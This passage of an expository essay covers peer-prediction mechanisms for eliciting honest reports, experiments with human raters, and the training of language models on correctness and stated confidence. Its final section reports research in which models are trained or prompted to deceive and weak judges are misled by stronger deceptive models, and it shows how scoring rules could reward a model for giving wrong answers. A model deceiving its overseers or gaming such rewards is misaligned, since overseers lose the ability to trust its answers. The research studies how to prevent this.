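On a poor airline, "bad" earns ln(0.60/0.20) = 1.10 and "good" earns ln(0.40/0.80) = −0.69. On an ordinary airline, "bad" earns −0.69 and "good" earns 0.12. A traveler who had a bad flight expects 0.38 from reporting "bad" and −0.37 from reporting "good". After a good flight, she expects 0.04 from "good" and −0.51 from "bad". The payment also distinguishes between late and stranded travelers, whom correlated agreement treats alike. A traveler whose flight was late expects 0.22 from "late" and 0.08 from "stranded".

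These figures assume that both shares have settled at their true values, so Radanovic's proofs let both the number of tasks and the number of peers on each task grow without limit. The proofs also assume that all travelers experience airlines in the same way. To show that honest reporting earns more than every other pattern except a relabeling, he also requires that no observation lead to a belief that is a mixture of the beliefs after other observations. This condition always fails with two types of airline and three kinds of flight. In this example, the probability that the airline is poor is 0.5 after a late flight, which lies between 0.1 after a good flight and 0.75 after being stranded.

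The *robust peer truth serum* is for agents who may differ in how they observe, and it makes do with one peer per task. It returns to dividing the reward for a match by how common the answer is, but takes that figure from the reports. A website can run it by sampling one review from each of M airlines, including her peer's review of the traveler's own airline. If her answer has a share s in this sample, she gets 1/s − 1 for a match with her peer and −1 otherwise. If nobody in the sample gave her answer, she gets 0. Let p be the overall probability of her answer and q the probability that her peer gives it. Averaging over the possible samples, she expects

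(q/p − 1) × (1 − (1 − p)^(M − 1)).

With two airlines, this is q − p, the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism. As M grows, it approaches q/p − 1, which is the single-task peer truth serum's payment minus a constant.

The second factor reduces the reward for rare answers when M is small. This matters if an observation also raises the relative probability of some other answer. Radanovic measures this with the *self-predictor*, which is the largest relative gain of any wrong answer divided by the honest answer's relative gain. If the self-predictor is 0.9 and the rarest answer has a probability of 0.08, then by the formula 29 airlines are enough. If the self-predictor is zero, two are enough. No number of airlines helps the late traveler, because "stranded" gains more for her than "late" does.

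| Mechanism | Tasks | Peers on each task | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 3 | 1 | Each observation makes all others less likely |
| Correlated agreement | 3, or many if the website estimates the signs | 1 | Every pair of agents has the same signs in Δ |
| Rebuilt peer prediction | At least 1 + 2 for each possible answer | 1 | All agents observe in the same way |
| Logarithmic peer truth serum | Very many | Very many | All agents observe in the same way |
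| Robust peer truth serum | More if answers are rare or easily confused | 1 | Each observation raises its own relative probability the most |

### When the tasks are not alike

All these mechanisms assume that agents can't tell the tasks apart before observing them. Suppose half the airlines are budget carriers with 60% bad flights, half are premium carriers with 10%, and everyone can tell them apart by name. Over all airlines, 35% of flights are bad. A traveler who has had a good flight on a budget carrier still expects her peer to report a bad one with probability 0.60. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, she expects a score of 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 for reporting "bad" and −0.25 for reporting "good", so she lies.

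She and her peer could earn even more without flying at all. If both call every budget carrier "bad" and every premium carrier "good", their reports always match on the airline they both review and match half the time across different airlines, so each earns 0.5, compared with 0.125 for honest reports. A website with reviews of hotels, headphones and novels has the same problem on a larger scale.

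The mechanism could compare budget carriers only with other budget carriers. But in this example, travelers would then earn nothing on average, because once they know the type of carrier, one passenger's flight doesn't help predict another's. The mechanism can reward only the correlation that remains after everyone has accounted for the known differences.

Sometimes only the agents can see how tasks differ. Students grading essays, for example, could agree to grade them by length. Shnayder and colleagues show that this can't earn them more than honest grading under correlated agreement if the positive entries of Δ add up to more for honest grades than for any such substitute. But graders can easily measure length and will never disagree about it, so this condition is hard to guarantee. Radanovic considers it unclear whether people would adopt such schemes in practice.

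### When strategies vary or data are scarce

The proofs also assume that each agent uses one strategy for all tasks. Shnayder and colleagues justify this assumption by having the website show the tasks to each agent in a random order. A plan such as "say 'bad' about the first five" then earns the same on average as saying "bad" at random with the same frequency.

Shuffling doesn't help if the traveler finds out that B is the airline she shares with her peer. She should then say "good" about B, which matches an honest peer 80% of the time, and "bad" about A, which matches his answer about C only 20% of the time. This raises her expected payment from 0.08 to 0.60. The website can prevent this by comparing her answer about B with both of his answers, since her answer about A then has no effect on that payment.

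Finally, there may be too few tasks for reliable estimates. Suppose a website with no knowledge of the signs collects pairs of reviews for 20 airlines. The probability that a given traveler is late and her peer stranded is just under 2%, so there is a 67% chance that no such pair appears. The website would then conclude that "late" and "stranded" don't go together and count them as a mismatch, which brings back the late traveler's incentive to exaggerate.

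If agents differ, the website may have to estimate correlations separately for different pairs of agents, which leaves less data for each estimate. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) mentions later work that reduces the data needed by sorting agents into clusters and estimating correlations for each cluster.

### Which reports can repeated tasks elicit?

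Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, study what any such mechanism could achieve. In their setting, agents know how observations arise, but the center knows only a set of possible ways they could arise. The center asks for a report that depends on the observation, such as the observation itself, a posterior or a mean. They call the report elicitable if a single payment rule makes honesty a strict equilibrium under every possibility in the set. Most of their results concern rules that score an agent's report on each task separately, although the score may use peers' reports on all tasks.

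When the number of possible reports is finite, there is an exact condition. Given the overall shares of the peers' reports, each report has a set of beliefs about a peer that an agent might hold when that report is the honest one. It must be possible to divide the space of beliefs into regions with flat boundaries, one for each report, so that each report's region contains all of its beliefs. With two answers, this means finding a cutoff between the two sets of beliefs. The regions may move as the overall shares change, but the formulas that define them can depend only linearly on the distribution of peers' reports on the other tasks, because the center sees a sample of those reports and not the distribution itself.

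One of their examples has three observations, 0, 1 and 2, and the center knows only that they are categorical. Suppose the overall shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and an agent believes that a peer observed these values with probabilities 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. Only 0 has become more likely, so she must have observed 0. Under correlated agreement, with scores of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, her expected payment is twice the increase in the probability of the value she reports, which is 0.2 for reporting 0 and −0.1 for reporting 1 or 2.

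If the overall shares had been one third each, the same belief could only have come from observing 2, and 2 would also have been her best report. A mechanism that uses only one task has to treat the two cases alike, so it fails in one of them. The center can use the other tasks to tell which case it is in.

But the center can't learn what the answers mean from repeated tasks alone. Suppose two agents label items "high" or "low", and the first gives one label to 80% of the items the second calls high and the other label to 80% of the items he calls low. The center can tell which of the first agent's labels means "high" only if it already knows that the agents tend to agree. Zheng and colleagues prove that if relabeling an agent's reports turns one possibility in the center's set into another, no payment rule works for both, even one that scores all her reports together. The center running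 the airline website avoids this problem because it knows that a bad flight makes other bad flights more likely.

### Posteriors and means

The center may want a belief about the world, such as the probability that an airline is poor. If agents' observations are independent given the state of the world, and the center knows the prior, a mechanism by Kong and Schoenebeck can elicit this. With two agents, it pays the logarithm of

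(her probability of "poor" × his) / 0.2 + (her probability of "ordinary" × his) / 0.8.

If both report 60%, the sum is 0.36/0.2 + 0.16/0.8 = 2, so each earns ln 2 = 0.69. If one reports 60% and the other 10%, each earns ln 0.75 = −0.29. After a bad flight, the traveler expects to earn 0.105 by honestly reporting 60%, 0.082 by reporting 40%, and −0.079 by reporting 10%.

Zheng and colleagues show that this works only if the peers' observations can distinguish all the states. Suppose there are three types of airline, with 10%, 35% and 60% bad flights. A traveler who is certain of the middle type and one who is evenly split between the other two both give a peer's flight a 35% chance of being bad, so no payment based on whether one peer's flight was bad can separate them. More airlines wouldn't help, but a second peer on the same airline would. In the same way, a second flight separated beliefs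 with the same mean when the center could check flights itself. When the center doesn't know exactly how observations depend on the state, the condition that peers' observations distinguish all the states is necessary for any mechanism that scores each task separately. If the center knows the prior, Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanism works whenever the condition holds.

Means are harder to elicit than whole distributions when the truth doesn't become known, although they are easy to elicit when it does. Zheng and colleagues consider two agents whose observations are conditionally independent, and a center that is at least slightly unsure how those observations arise. They prove that by scoring tasks separately, the center can elicit a linear summary of the posterior only if it could calculate the entire posterior from that summary. A mean is enough for that calculation when there are two types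 of airline, but not when there are three.

A small case shows why. Suppose airlines have a quality of 1, 2 or 3, all equally common, and the website asks each traveler for the mean of her belief about an airline's quality. The chances of each kind of flight could follow either of two patterns:

| Peer's flight | Chance at quality 1, 2, 3 (pattern I) | Chance at quality 1, 2, 3 (pattern II) | Peer's honest mean in both |
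|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Fair | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Bad | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.0, 0.3 | 1.6 |

Under pattern I, a traveler believes the three qualities have probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so her honest mean is 2.4. Under pattern II, she believes the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so her honest mean is 2.6. Under both patterns, she expects her peer to report 2.4 with probability 0.44 and each of the other two means with probability 0.28, and the peers' reports on all other airlines are divided equally among the three means. A given report therefore has the same expected payment under both patterns, and she will misreport under at least one of them.

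If the website asked for full distributions, a peer with a good flight would report 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 under pattern I but 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 under pattern II, and the website could base payments on the difference. A website that wants the mean should therefore ask for the full distribution and calculate the mean itself.

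## Uninformative agreement, effort and the evidence from human subjects

The mechanisms described so far make honesty a traveler's best reply if her peers are honest, but they may not be. Suppose every other traveler answers "bad" about every airline. Her own flight then doesn't help her predict their answers, so she has no reason to let it affect hers. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*. Waggoner and Chen proved that every mechanism that relies only on agents' reports has at least one.

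Such an equilibrium can pay more than honesty. Under the divergence-based truth serum with quadratic scores, honest travelers earn 0.70 on average. If they all answer "bad" and predict that 100% of their peers will do the same, every prediction is perfect, nobody is penalized, and everyone earns 1. Mechanisms that use many tasks pay nothing for repeating one answer, but they can still reward people for agreeing on something irrelevant.

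### Agreement on a cheap feature

Students who grade essays by length save themselves the work of judging quality. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give figures for an imaginary class. Graders who judge quality are right 70% of the time, so two of them agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of essays. Those who judge only the writing are right 90% of the time and agree on 82%. Those who look only at length always agree. Half the essays are good, half are well written and half are long, so grades on two different essays match half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, which subtracts that rate, would then pay as follows:

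| What both graders judge | Expected payment | Effort, skilled grader | Effort, other graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.08 | 5 | 10 |
| Writing | 0.32 | 2 | 4 |
| Length | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

Length has nothing to do with quality in this example, yet it pays best and takes the least effort.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that no knowledge-free mechanism can rule this out if it uses only agents' reports. Their proof assumes that agents can observe more than one thing about each item. Of any two kinds of observation that the mechanism could elicit honestly, one pays at least as well as the other, and the center may want the one that pays less. Since the center doesn't know how either is distributed, it can't adjust the payments to favor the one it wants, so honesty about that observation is not the best-paid equilibrium.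 If the observation it wants takes effort and the other takes none, every agent is strictly worse off reporting the wanted one honestly, even when the two pay the same.

### Why peer comparison can make spot checks less effective

The center can often check a few reports itself. A teaching assistant can regrade some essays, and a travel website can send inspectors on some flights. For the reports that nobody checks, the center can pay a flat fee or base the payment on a comparison with peers' reports. Gao and colleagues prove that the second option can require more checks, even though it seems to make better use of the data.

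Suppose the website checks each report with probability p, using Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula with inspectors in place of peers. Inspectors' flights are like everyone else's, so an honest report earns 0.08 on average when checked. Observing a flight carefully takes a traveler effort worth 0.02. She could instead answer "bad" for airlines in the first half of the alphabet and "good" for the rest, which takes no effort and earns zero when checked.

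With a flat fee for unchecked reports, honesty earns her an extra 0.08p and costs her 0.02, so she gains from it if p is above 25%. Above that threshold, honesty is her best policy whatever her peers report, because their reports don't affect her payment.

With peer comparison, honest travelers earn 0.08 whether or not the website checks them, or 0.06 after subtracting 0.02 for effort. Travelers who all go by the alphabet earn 0.50 whenever the website doesn't check them, or 0.50(1 − p) on average. Being honest earns them more only if p is above 88%. The website could also try to give each traveler a reason to leave the arrangement. A traveler who leaves earns 0.08p − 0.02, which exceeds 0.50(1 − p) only if p is above about 90%.

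The general argument has the same structure. Let h and l be the expected payments for honest and cheap reports when the center checks them, H and L the payments when it compares them with peers, and c the cost of effort. Everyone prefers the honest equilibrium only if

p(h − l) > c + (1 − p)(L − H).

A flat fee removes the last term. If reporting the low-effort feature earns at least as much as honesty in peer comparison (L ≥ H), peer comparison can't reduce the number of checks needed. Nor can it reduce the number needed to break up the low-effort equilibrium, because an agent who leaves it gives up peer payments. Gao and colleagues verify the condition for a dozen published mechanisms, assuming a feature that takes no effort to observe, looks the same to all agents, and takes each possible value equally often. For the mechanisms that also ask for predictions, they assume a symmetric scoring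 rule.

The result depends on what the center requires. If the website only needs honesty to be an equilibrium, peer comparison requires no checks in this example. Among honest peers, a careful traveler earns 0.06 and one who goes by the alphabet earns nothing. The case against peer comparison is therefore strong only if people tend to find the better-paid equilibrium, and we can't tell from theory whether they do. The analysis also counts checks but not payments, because its authors have grades and points in mind. And it requires trusted evaluators, who may not exist for questions of taste.

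The center can also use peer comparison without treating all agents alike. In a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that Gao and colleagues discuss, teaching assistants check a top layer of students, and peer prediction rewards the layers below. Because the top layer has to be honest, the next layer has a reason to be honest too, and so on down. Honesty is the only equilibrium, but students must know which layer they are in.

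### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) try to solve the problem without any checks. Agents give both reports in their Disagreement Mechanism, which builds on the divergence-based truth serum they devised independently. The mechanism combines individual rewards for agreement with a reward for disagreement across the whole group.

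Honest travelers who give different answers also make different predictions, which form two distinct clusters at 40% and 15%. The group earns more when the clusters are clearer. If the travelers have agreed to answer "bad", each gains individually by predicting that the others will say "bad". Their predictions are then all the same, and the group loses its reward for disagreement.

In this mechanism, agents earn more when all report honestly than in any other equilibrium in which all use the same strategy, except for relabelings such as exchanging "good" and "bad", which pay the same. No knowledge-free mechanism can always pay more for honesty than for a relabeling. The mirror-image country, where most flights go badly, shows why. Travelers in our country who exchange the two answers, and adjust their predictions to match, send the same reports as honest travelers there, and vice versa. A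 mechanism that paid more for honesty than for exchanging the answers in one country would therefore pay less for honesty in the other.

Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelings unnatural and risky because they require extreme coordination. The greater problem is that their model gives each agent only one observation. If travelers can also see an airline's name, the impossibility argument about features that take little effort to observe also applies to their mechanism.

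### Paying for expertise

Experts have a similar problem even if nobody is lazy or colluding. Most people guess that Florida is the American state closest to Africa, but the correct answer is Maine. Someone who knows this and expects to be paid for agreeing with others may do best to answer "Florida".

In their 2018 paper, Kong and Schoenebeck assume that people with more expertise know what less expert people believe. Someone who has looked up the answer also knows that most people will say Florida, and a careful grader can guess what grade a classmate would give after checking only the grammar. The center therefore asks each agent for her own answer and for predictions of less informed agents' answers. It pays more for information that is harder to obtain, partly by measuring what two reports have in common once a third is known, so two grades based on length have nothing in common once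 the center knows the length.

The extra assumption lets the center distinguish features that take little effort to observe from those that take more, which it couldn't do in the impossibility argument. But the center must either know how the features rank or have enough tasks to learn the ranking from the reports. It is less clear what happens if graders coordinate on a feature the center hasn't thought of.

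### Experiments with information reports

Gao (2014), in *Eliciting and Aggregating Truthful and Noisy Information*, tested whether people find the honest equilibrium of a mechanism that Jurca and Faltings published in 2009, a form of peer prediction that can compare an agent with several peers at once. In the experiment, 1,988 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played 861 games based on a Halloween story. Each player receives a candy from a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time, and both give out gummy bears the rest of the time. A clown then asks the players which candy they received and pays them according to a table they can all see.

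In four of the five treatments, groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player earned a dollar plus her average payment per round. The results exclude 37 games in which a player lost connection.

| Payment rule | Honest play pays | Uninformative play pays | Games | Ended honest | Ended uninformative |
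|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 103 | 4 | 52 |
| Agreement on either candy pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 104 | 4 | 44 |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | 103 | 0 | 5 |
| Unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | 103 | 0 | 2 |

The remaining games didn't settle into any of these patterns. Gao classified the games by using a statistical model to infer players' strategies from their reports. Simply checking which equilibrium the reports were consistent with gave almost the same counts.

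The last two payment rules discouraged unanimous answers but didn't produce honest groups. Under the third rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to answering at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out which answers paid more. In the fifth treatment, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two thirds of them were honest in every round.

This is good evidence that people don't settle on an honest equilibrium just because one exists. The instructions told players that they could claim either candy, and nobody told them that honesty would pay if the others were honest, so any push toward honesty had to come from the payment table. The comparison with flat pay is less clean, because the players on flat pay also had no group to coordinate with and saw nobody else's claims. Looking at a candy takes no effort, so their honesty is weak evidence about tasks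 that people would rather skip. Fixed groups and many rounds also make coordination easier than it would be among strangers who each review a different set of airlines.

Radanovic studied a task that did require effort. Students in an artificial intelligence course graded classmates' answers to three programming quizzes, with the correct solutions in front of them, and earned bonus points toward their own grades. Three groups rotated through a flat reward, output agreement, and a simplified version of the robust peer truth serum. The teaching assistants' grades served as the ground truth.

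On the first two quizzes, where each student graded four partial solutions, the schemes produced no significant differences. On the third, Radanovic had each student grade ten. The 16 students under the peer truth serum then made errors in 6.9% of their grades, compared with 10.5% for the 16 under output agreement and 12.0% for the 14 with a flat reward. The p-values for the serum's advantage were 0.026 and 0.0497.

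This result is weaker than it looks. It comes from one quiz out of three, and neither p-value would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Each scheme applied to only one group on that quiz, so the group under the serum may have contained better graders. Participation was also voluntary. And because each group worked through a tutorial on its own scheme, the study can't separate the effect of the payments from the effect of explaining them.

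Other crowdsourcing studies also favor comparison with peers. Radanovic cites one in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching one randomly chosen peer raised accuracy more than a bonus for matching the known answer. The task has no obvious feature that workers could agree on with less effort, so counting correctly is probably the easiest way to match a peer.

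### Experiments with predictions

The *binarized scoring rule* uses a quadratic score as the chance of winning a fixed prize, so that attitudes to risk don't matter. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) tested it on 299 students with a task in which the honest answer was obvious. The experimenters told participants the probability of drawing a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability. A report of q gave them a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if the urn was red, and 1 − q² if it was blue.

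All five groups faced these incentives and were told that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed only in what else they learned about the payment.

| What participants learned | False reports |
|---|---|
| The chances of winning for any report they considered | 41.5% |
| The same, with a calculator that combined the chances | 32.5% |
| Their chances after each round, first two rounds | 21.7% |
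| Their chances after each round, last two rounds | 34.1% |
| A description of the procedure without numbers | 24.5% |
| No details | 20.6% |

In the group with full information, only 15% of participants reported the truth in all ten rounds. When the true probability wasn't 50%, more than half the reports were false, and about half of those moved toward 50%.

The numbers on the screen made false reports tempting. Someone who knows that the urn is red with probability 0.8, and reports 0.8, has a 96% chance of winning if it is red and 36% if it is blue. If she reports 0.7, these become 91% and 51%. The 15-point gain if the urn is blue looks better than the five-point loss if it is red, but red is four times as likely, so her overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. Even with the calculator, which displayed the overall chance, subjects reported falsely more often than the group that saw no numbers.

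Mistakes were also cheap. Honest reports of the stated probabilities earned $6.27 on average, and always answering 50% earned $6.00.

Because the payment rule never varied, the differences between groups must come from the information about it. The best group was told no details of the rule, so it can't have been responding to them. Its members may have trusted the statement that honesty pays, or just copied the number they were given. Danz and colleagues gave every group that statement, so they can't say how much it contributed. The task was also easier than predicting peers' answers. When participants had to update the probability after seeing a ball from the urn, 37% of reports in the fully informed group were more than 15 points from the correct value, compared with 27% in the group without details.

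### Experiments with both reports

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items didn't exist, so the researchers could detect false claims. People paid according to their truth serum scores claimed to recognize fewer invented items than control groups did, even when they had a competing incentive to exaggerate. Some participants were paid this way without any explanation, and they claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. This suggests that the payments can reduce false claims even without an explanation, at least when people see the results repeatedly.

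John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, used the serum in an anonymous survey that asked psychologists whether they had engaged in such practices. Nobody could check the answers. According to Gao, the group with truth serum incentives admitted to more of these practices than the control group. This shows greater honesty if we assume that few people confess to things they haven't done. But a respondent can't calculate her score without knowing everyone else's answers, so she has to trust that honesty will raise it. The higher admission rate may therefore be due to the promise that honesty would be rewarded, and not to the scoring itself.

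A study by Shaw and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. They tried many payment schemes on workers who classified the content of a website, and Radanovic reports that schemes based on agreement did best. But Gao points out that the researchers described the truth serum to one group without paying those workers by its scores, so any effect in that group came from the description.

### Is the prediction worth the trouble?

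People reason poorly about probabilities, so they find it harder to give a prediction than a single answer. Gao chose a mechanism without predictions partly for this reason and partly because a table of payments is easier to explain than a scoring formula.

Asking for predictions lets the center do without knowledge of agents' beliefs, and can help it make collusion less profitable or recognize expertise. These benefits depend on the quality of the predictions, because careless predictions can undermine the information reports. In the robust truth serum of Witkowski and Parkes, one traveler's prediction sets the cutoff for another's answer. Suppose travelers respond to the scoring rule as many of the students did, and all predict 50%. The cutoff is then 50%, as under output agreement, and a traveler who had a bad flight does best to answer "good". A center with many similar tasks avoids this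 risk because it doesn't need predictions.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions, because the center can then make each mistake cost more. The website could ask whether more or fewer than 30% of other passengers had a bad flight. The original traveler's two predictions, 40% and 15%, would lead to different answers, but the frequent flyer would answer "fewer" after either kind of flight. To choose a useful cutoff, the website would again need to know what its travelers believe.

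## Language models and their human raters as reporting agents

Language models are convenient subjects for these mechanisms. People find it tedious to state probabilities and often get them wrong, but a language model will produce a probability for anything, and anyone who runs an open model can also read probabilities directly from its calculations. It is less clear that language models have beliefs of the kind the theory requires, or that a payment affects them as it affects a traveler.

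### Answers, stated confidence and token probabilities

Suppose the website asks a language model whether an airline is poor. Its yes-or-no answer has the form of an information report. If the website also asks how confident the model is, the reply is a prediction report about the world, because it gives the probability that the answer is right. If the website asks what share of people would say yes, the reply is a prediction report about peers.

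A language model's answer is more like a vote for Philadelphia than a traveler's report of a bad flight, since it condenses whatever evidence the training text contained. Most systems also sample their output randomly, so the same question might produce "yes" in six runs out of ten. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) treats this frequency as the model's belief and each sampled answer as an observation drawn from it. In the paper's sense, an honest answer reflects what the model has learned, which may be false.

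A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Before a one-word answer, these probabilities form a distribution over the possible answers. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) used them to measure how eight models changed their credence in 73,080 controlled exchanges. Reading the probabilities directly gives the same result every time and avoids replies that a program can't interpret. Incentives don't affect this measurement, because the model doesn't choose what to report.

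But a number read in this way may be a poor forecast. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason before answering and found that the token probabilities of its final answers differed from its success rate by 36 percentage points on average. By the time the model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually led to that answer already, which inflates the probability. The probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than any other measure of confidence in that test.

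The comparison between a language model and a paid agent is even looser. A traveler works out which report pays best, or trusts the website's claim that an honest one does. In reinforcement learning, a program samples a model's outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The model need not represent the scoring rule. A strictly proper rule determines the direction in which training pushes the model, but training may stop before reaching the best-scoring reports or get stuck elsewhere.

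Training also changes what an honest forecast is. A traveler with a mistaken prior does best to report her mistaken belief. But if the center trains a model by scoring its stated confidence against the truth over thousands of questions, that confidence moves toward how often such answers are right. The center gets a more useful number, but can't conclude that the model has revealed a belief it already held.

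A model's predictions about itself may contain little private knowledge either. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), 12 models predicted their own behavior, given information about the test item. Their predictions correlated with that behavior at only 0.24 on average, ranging from 0.14 to 0.35 across models. Adding the average behavior of other models raised the correlation to 0.56, but the combination did little more than follow the better of the two predictors on each evaluation, so most of the accuracy must have come from knowing how models in general behave.

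### Training on correctness and on stated confidence

When the center knows the right answers, it can reward a model for giving them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explain why this isn't enough.

A model can produce false statements even if it learned from text without errors. If the text never mentions someone's birthday and the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, it will name a wrong date 364 times out of 365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a general lower bound on such errors by using the model to classify statements as true or false. Half the test statements are true and half are randomly chosen false ones. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible false statements. The rate at which the model generates false statements is at least twice the classification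 error rate, minus both the ratio of possible true statements to possible false ones and a term for poor calibration.

In the birthday example, 1/365 is less than 1/364, so the detector calls every date false and is wrong half the time. The calibration term is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, almost exactly the true error rate. The paper also relates errors on arbitrary facts like birthdays to the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% wrong before any further training.

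The model could say that it doesn't know, but the usual right-or-wrong grading gives it no reason to. In May 2025, the open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, although the question told it to answer only if it knew. An announced confidence threshold would reward abstaining, as we have seen. Damani and colleagues instead have the model state its confidence q along with each answer, and pay

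y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting confidence q = p. The expected reward is then p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Pęski and Stewart's student earned a similar combination of rewards and still gained by choosing an option she knew was wrong. The difference is the weight k on the squared error of the stated probability. A model that honestly reports a probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − kp(1 − p). With k = 1, this always rises with p. The student's score is equivalent to k = 2, apart from a constant, so her best option, at p = 0.4, gives −0.08, while an option she knows is wrong gives 0. Whenever k is above 1, the model would do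 better to replace some of its answers with ones it knows are wrong.

With the logarithmic rule, a model can earn more by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence than by giving its best answer, whatever the penalty's weight. At a weight of 1, this happens when its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. A larger reward for correctness lowers this cutoff but never removes it. Rewarding only the accuracy of the stated confidence would be worse, because the model could earn a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and reporting zero confidence.

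Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. *Calibration error* in the table is the gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence.

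| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with confidence from a second trained model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Scoring confidence barely reduced accuracy. The improvement in calibration came mainly from the reward rather than from prompting the model to think about its uncertainty. Adding such a prompt to the model trained on correctness reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it from the model trained on the combined reward raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09. After training on mathematics, the calibration errors were 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with the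 combined reward.

A forecast can be uninformative even when its calibration error is low. A model that gave 62% confidence every time would have almost no calibration error on HotpotQA, and its average squared error would be 0.24. The trained model's was 0.21, so its confidence was only a little help to users in deciding which answers to trust. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and it sometimes gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 100%. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

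### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

For questions whose answers nobody can check, developers often ask another model to act as a judge. A weak judge may fail to notice that a stronger model is misleading it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replace the judgment with Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism for a source, a target and an expert:

1. Several participating models answer a question and show their reasoning. One of them is the source and another is the target.
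2. A separate model, the expert, computes the probability of the target's text from the question alone.
3. The expert computes that probability again after reading the source's text.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.
5. The roles rotate through all pairs of participants, and through all experts if there are several.

The source's answer affects only the later prediction. As in the original mechanism, the source therefore does best by answering honestly if its peers are honest and the expert is well informed.

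The mechanism uses predictions, but it asks the scored model only for an information report. A third model, the expert, converts the source's answer into a forecast, as the website did in the original peer prediction method. The center no longer has to know the participants' beliefs, but it has to trust the expert's. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), which used a language model to predict one reviewer's text from another's, calls it a strong assumption that such predictions match the true probabilities. The mechanism can also reward experts for accurate predictions, but Qiu and colleagues did not use this reward in their experiments.

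They prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward if all participants and experts share a prior, but models that learned from different data may not share one. A further theorem allows priors to differ if there are enough participants and experts, all from the same population. The required number depends on how far one answer can shift the log-probability of another, and on how far log-probabilities can differ between priors. If these two limits add up to only 1, there are four possible answers, and the center accepts gains from lying of up to 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 720 participants and as many experts. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the case for the method depends on the experiment's results.

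For that experiment, the researchers collected 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law, and set the correct answers aside. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The expert, SmolLM-135M, was about one-sixtieth the size of the participants. The Llama model regained most of the accuracy it had lost, and more than it regained when the training relied on a 7-billion-parameter judge. But only one of the four participants that supplied answers was told to deceive, so honest answers were in the majority.

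In other tests, each participant was a copy of the same model, prompted to be either honest or deceptive. Scores distinguished the two better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can often work out the target's answer alone, so the source's answer hardly matters. A weak expert relies on the source, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more. Judges, by contrast, performed worse when they were much weaker than the participants, and did worse than chance against deceptive models five to 20 times their size.

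The results for correctness are much less encouraging. This table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was right:

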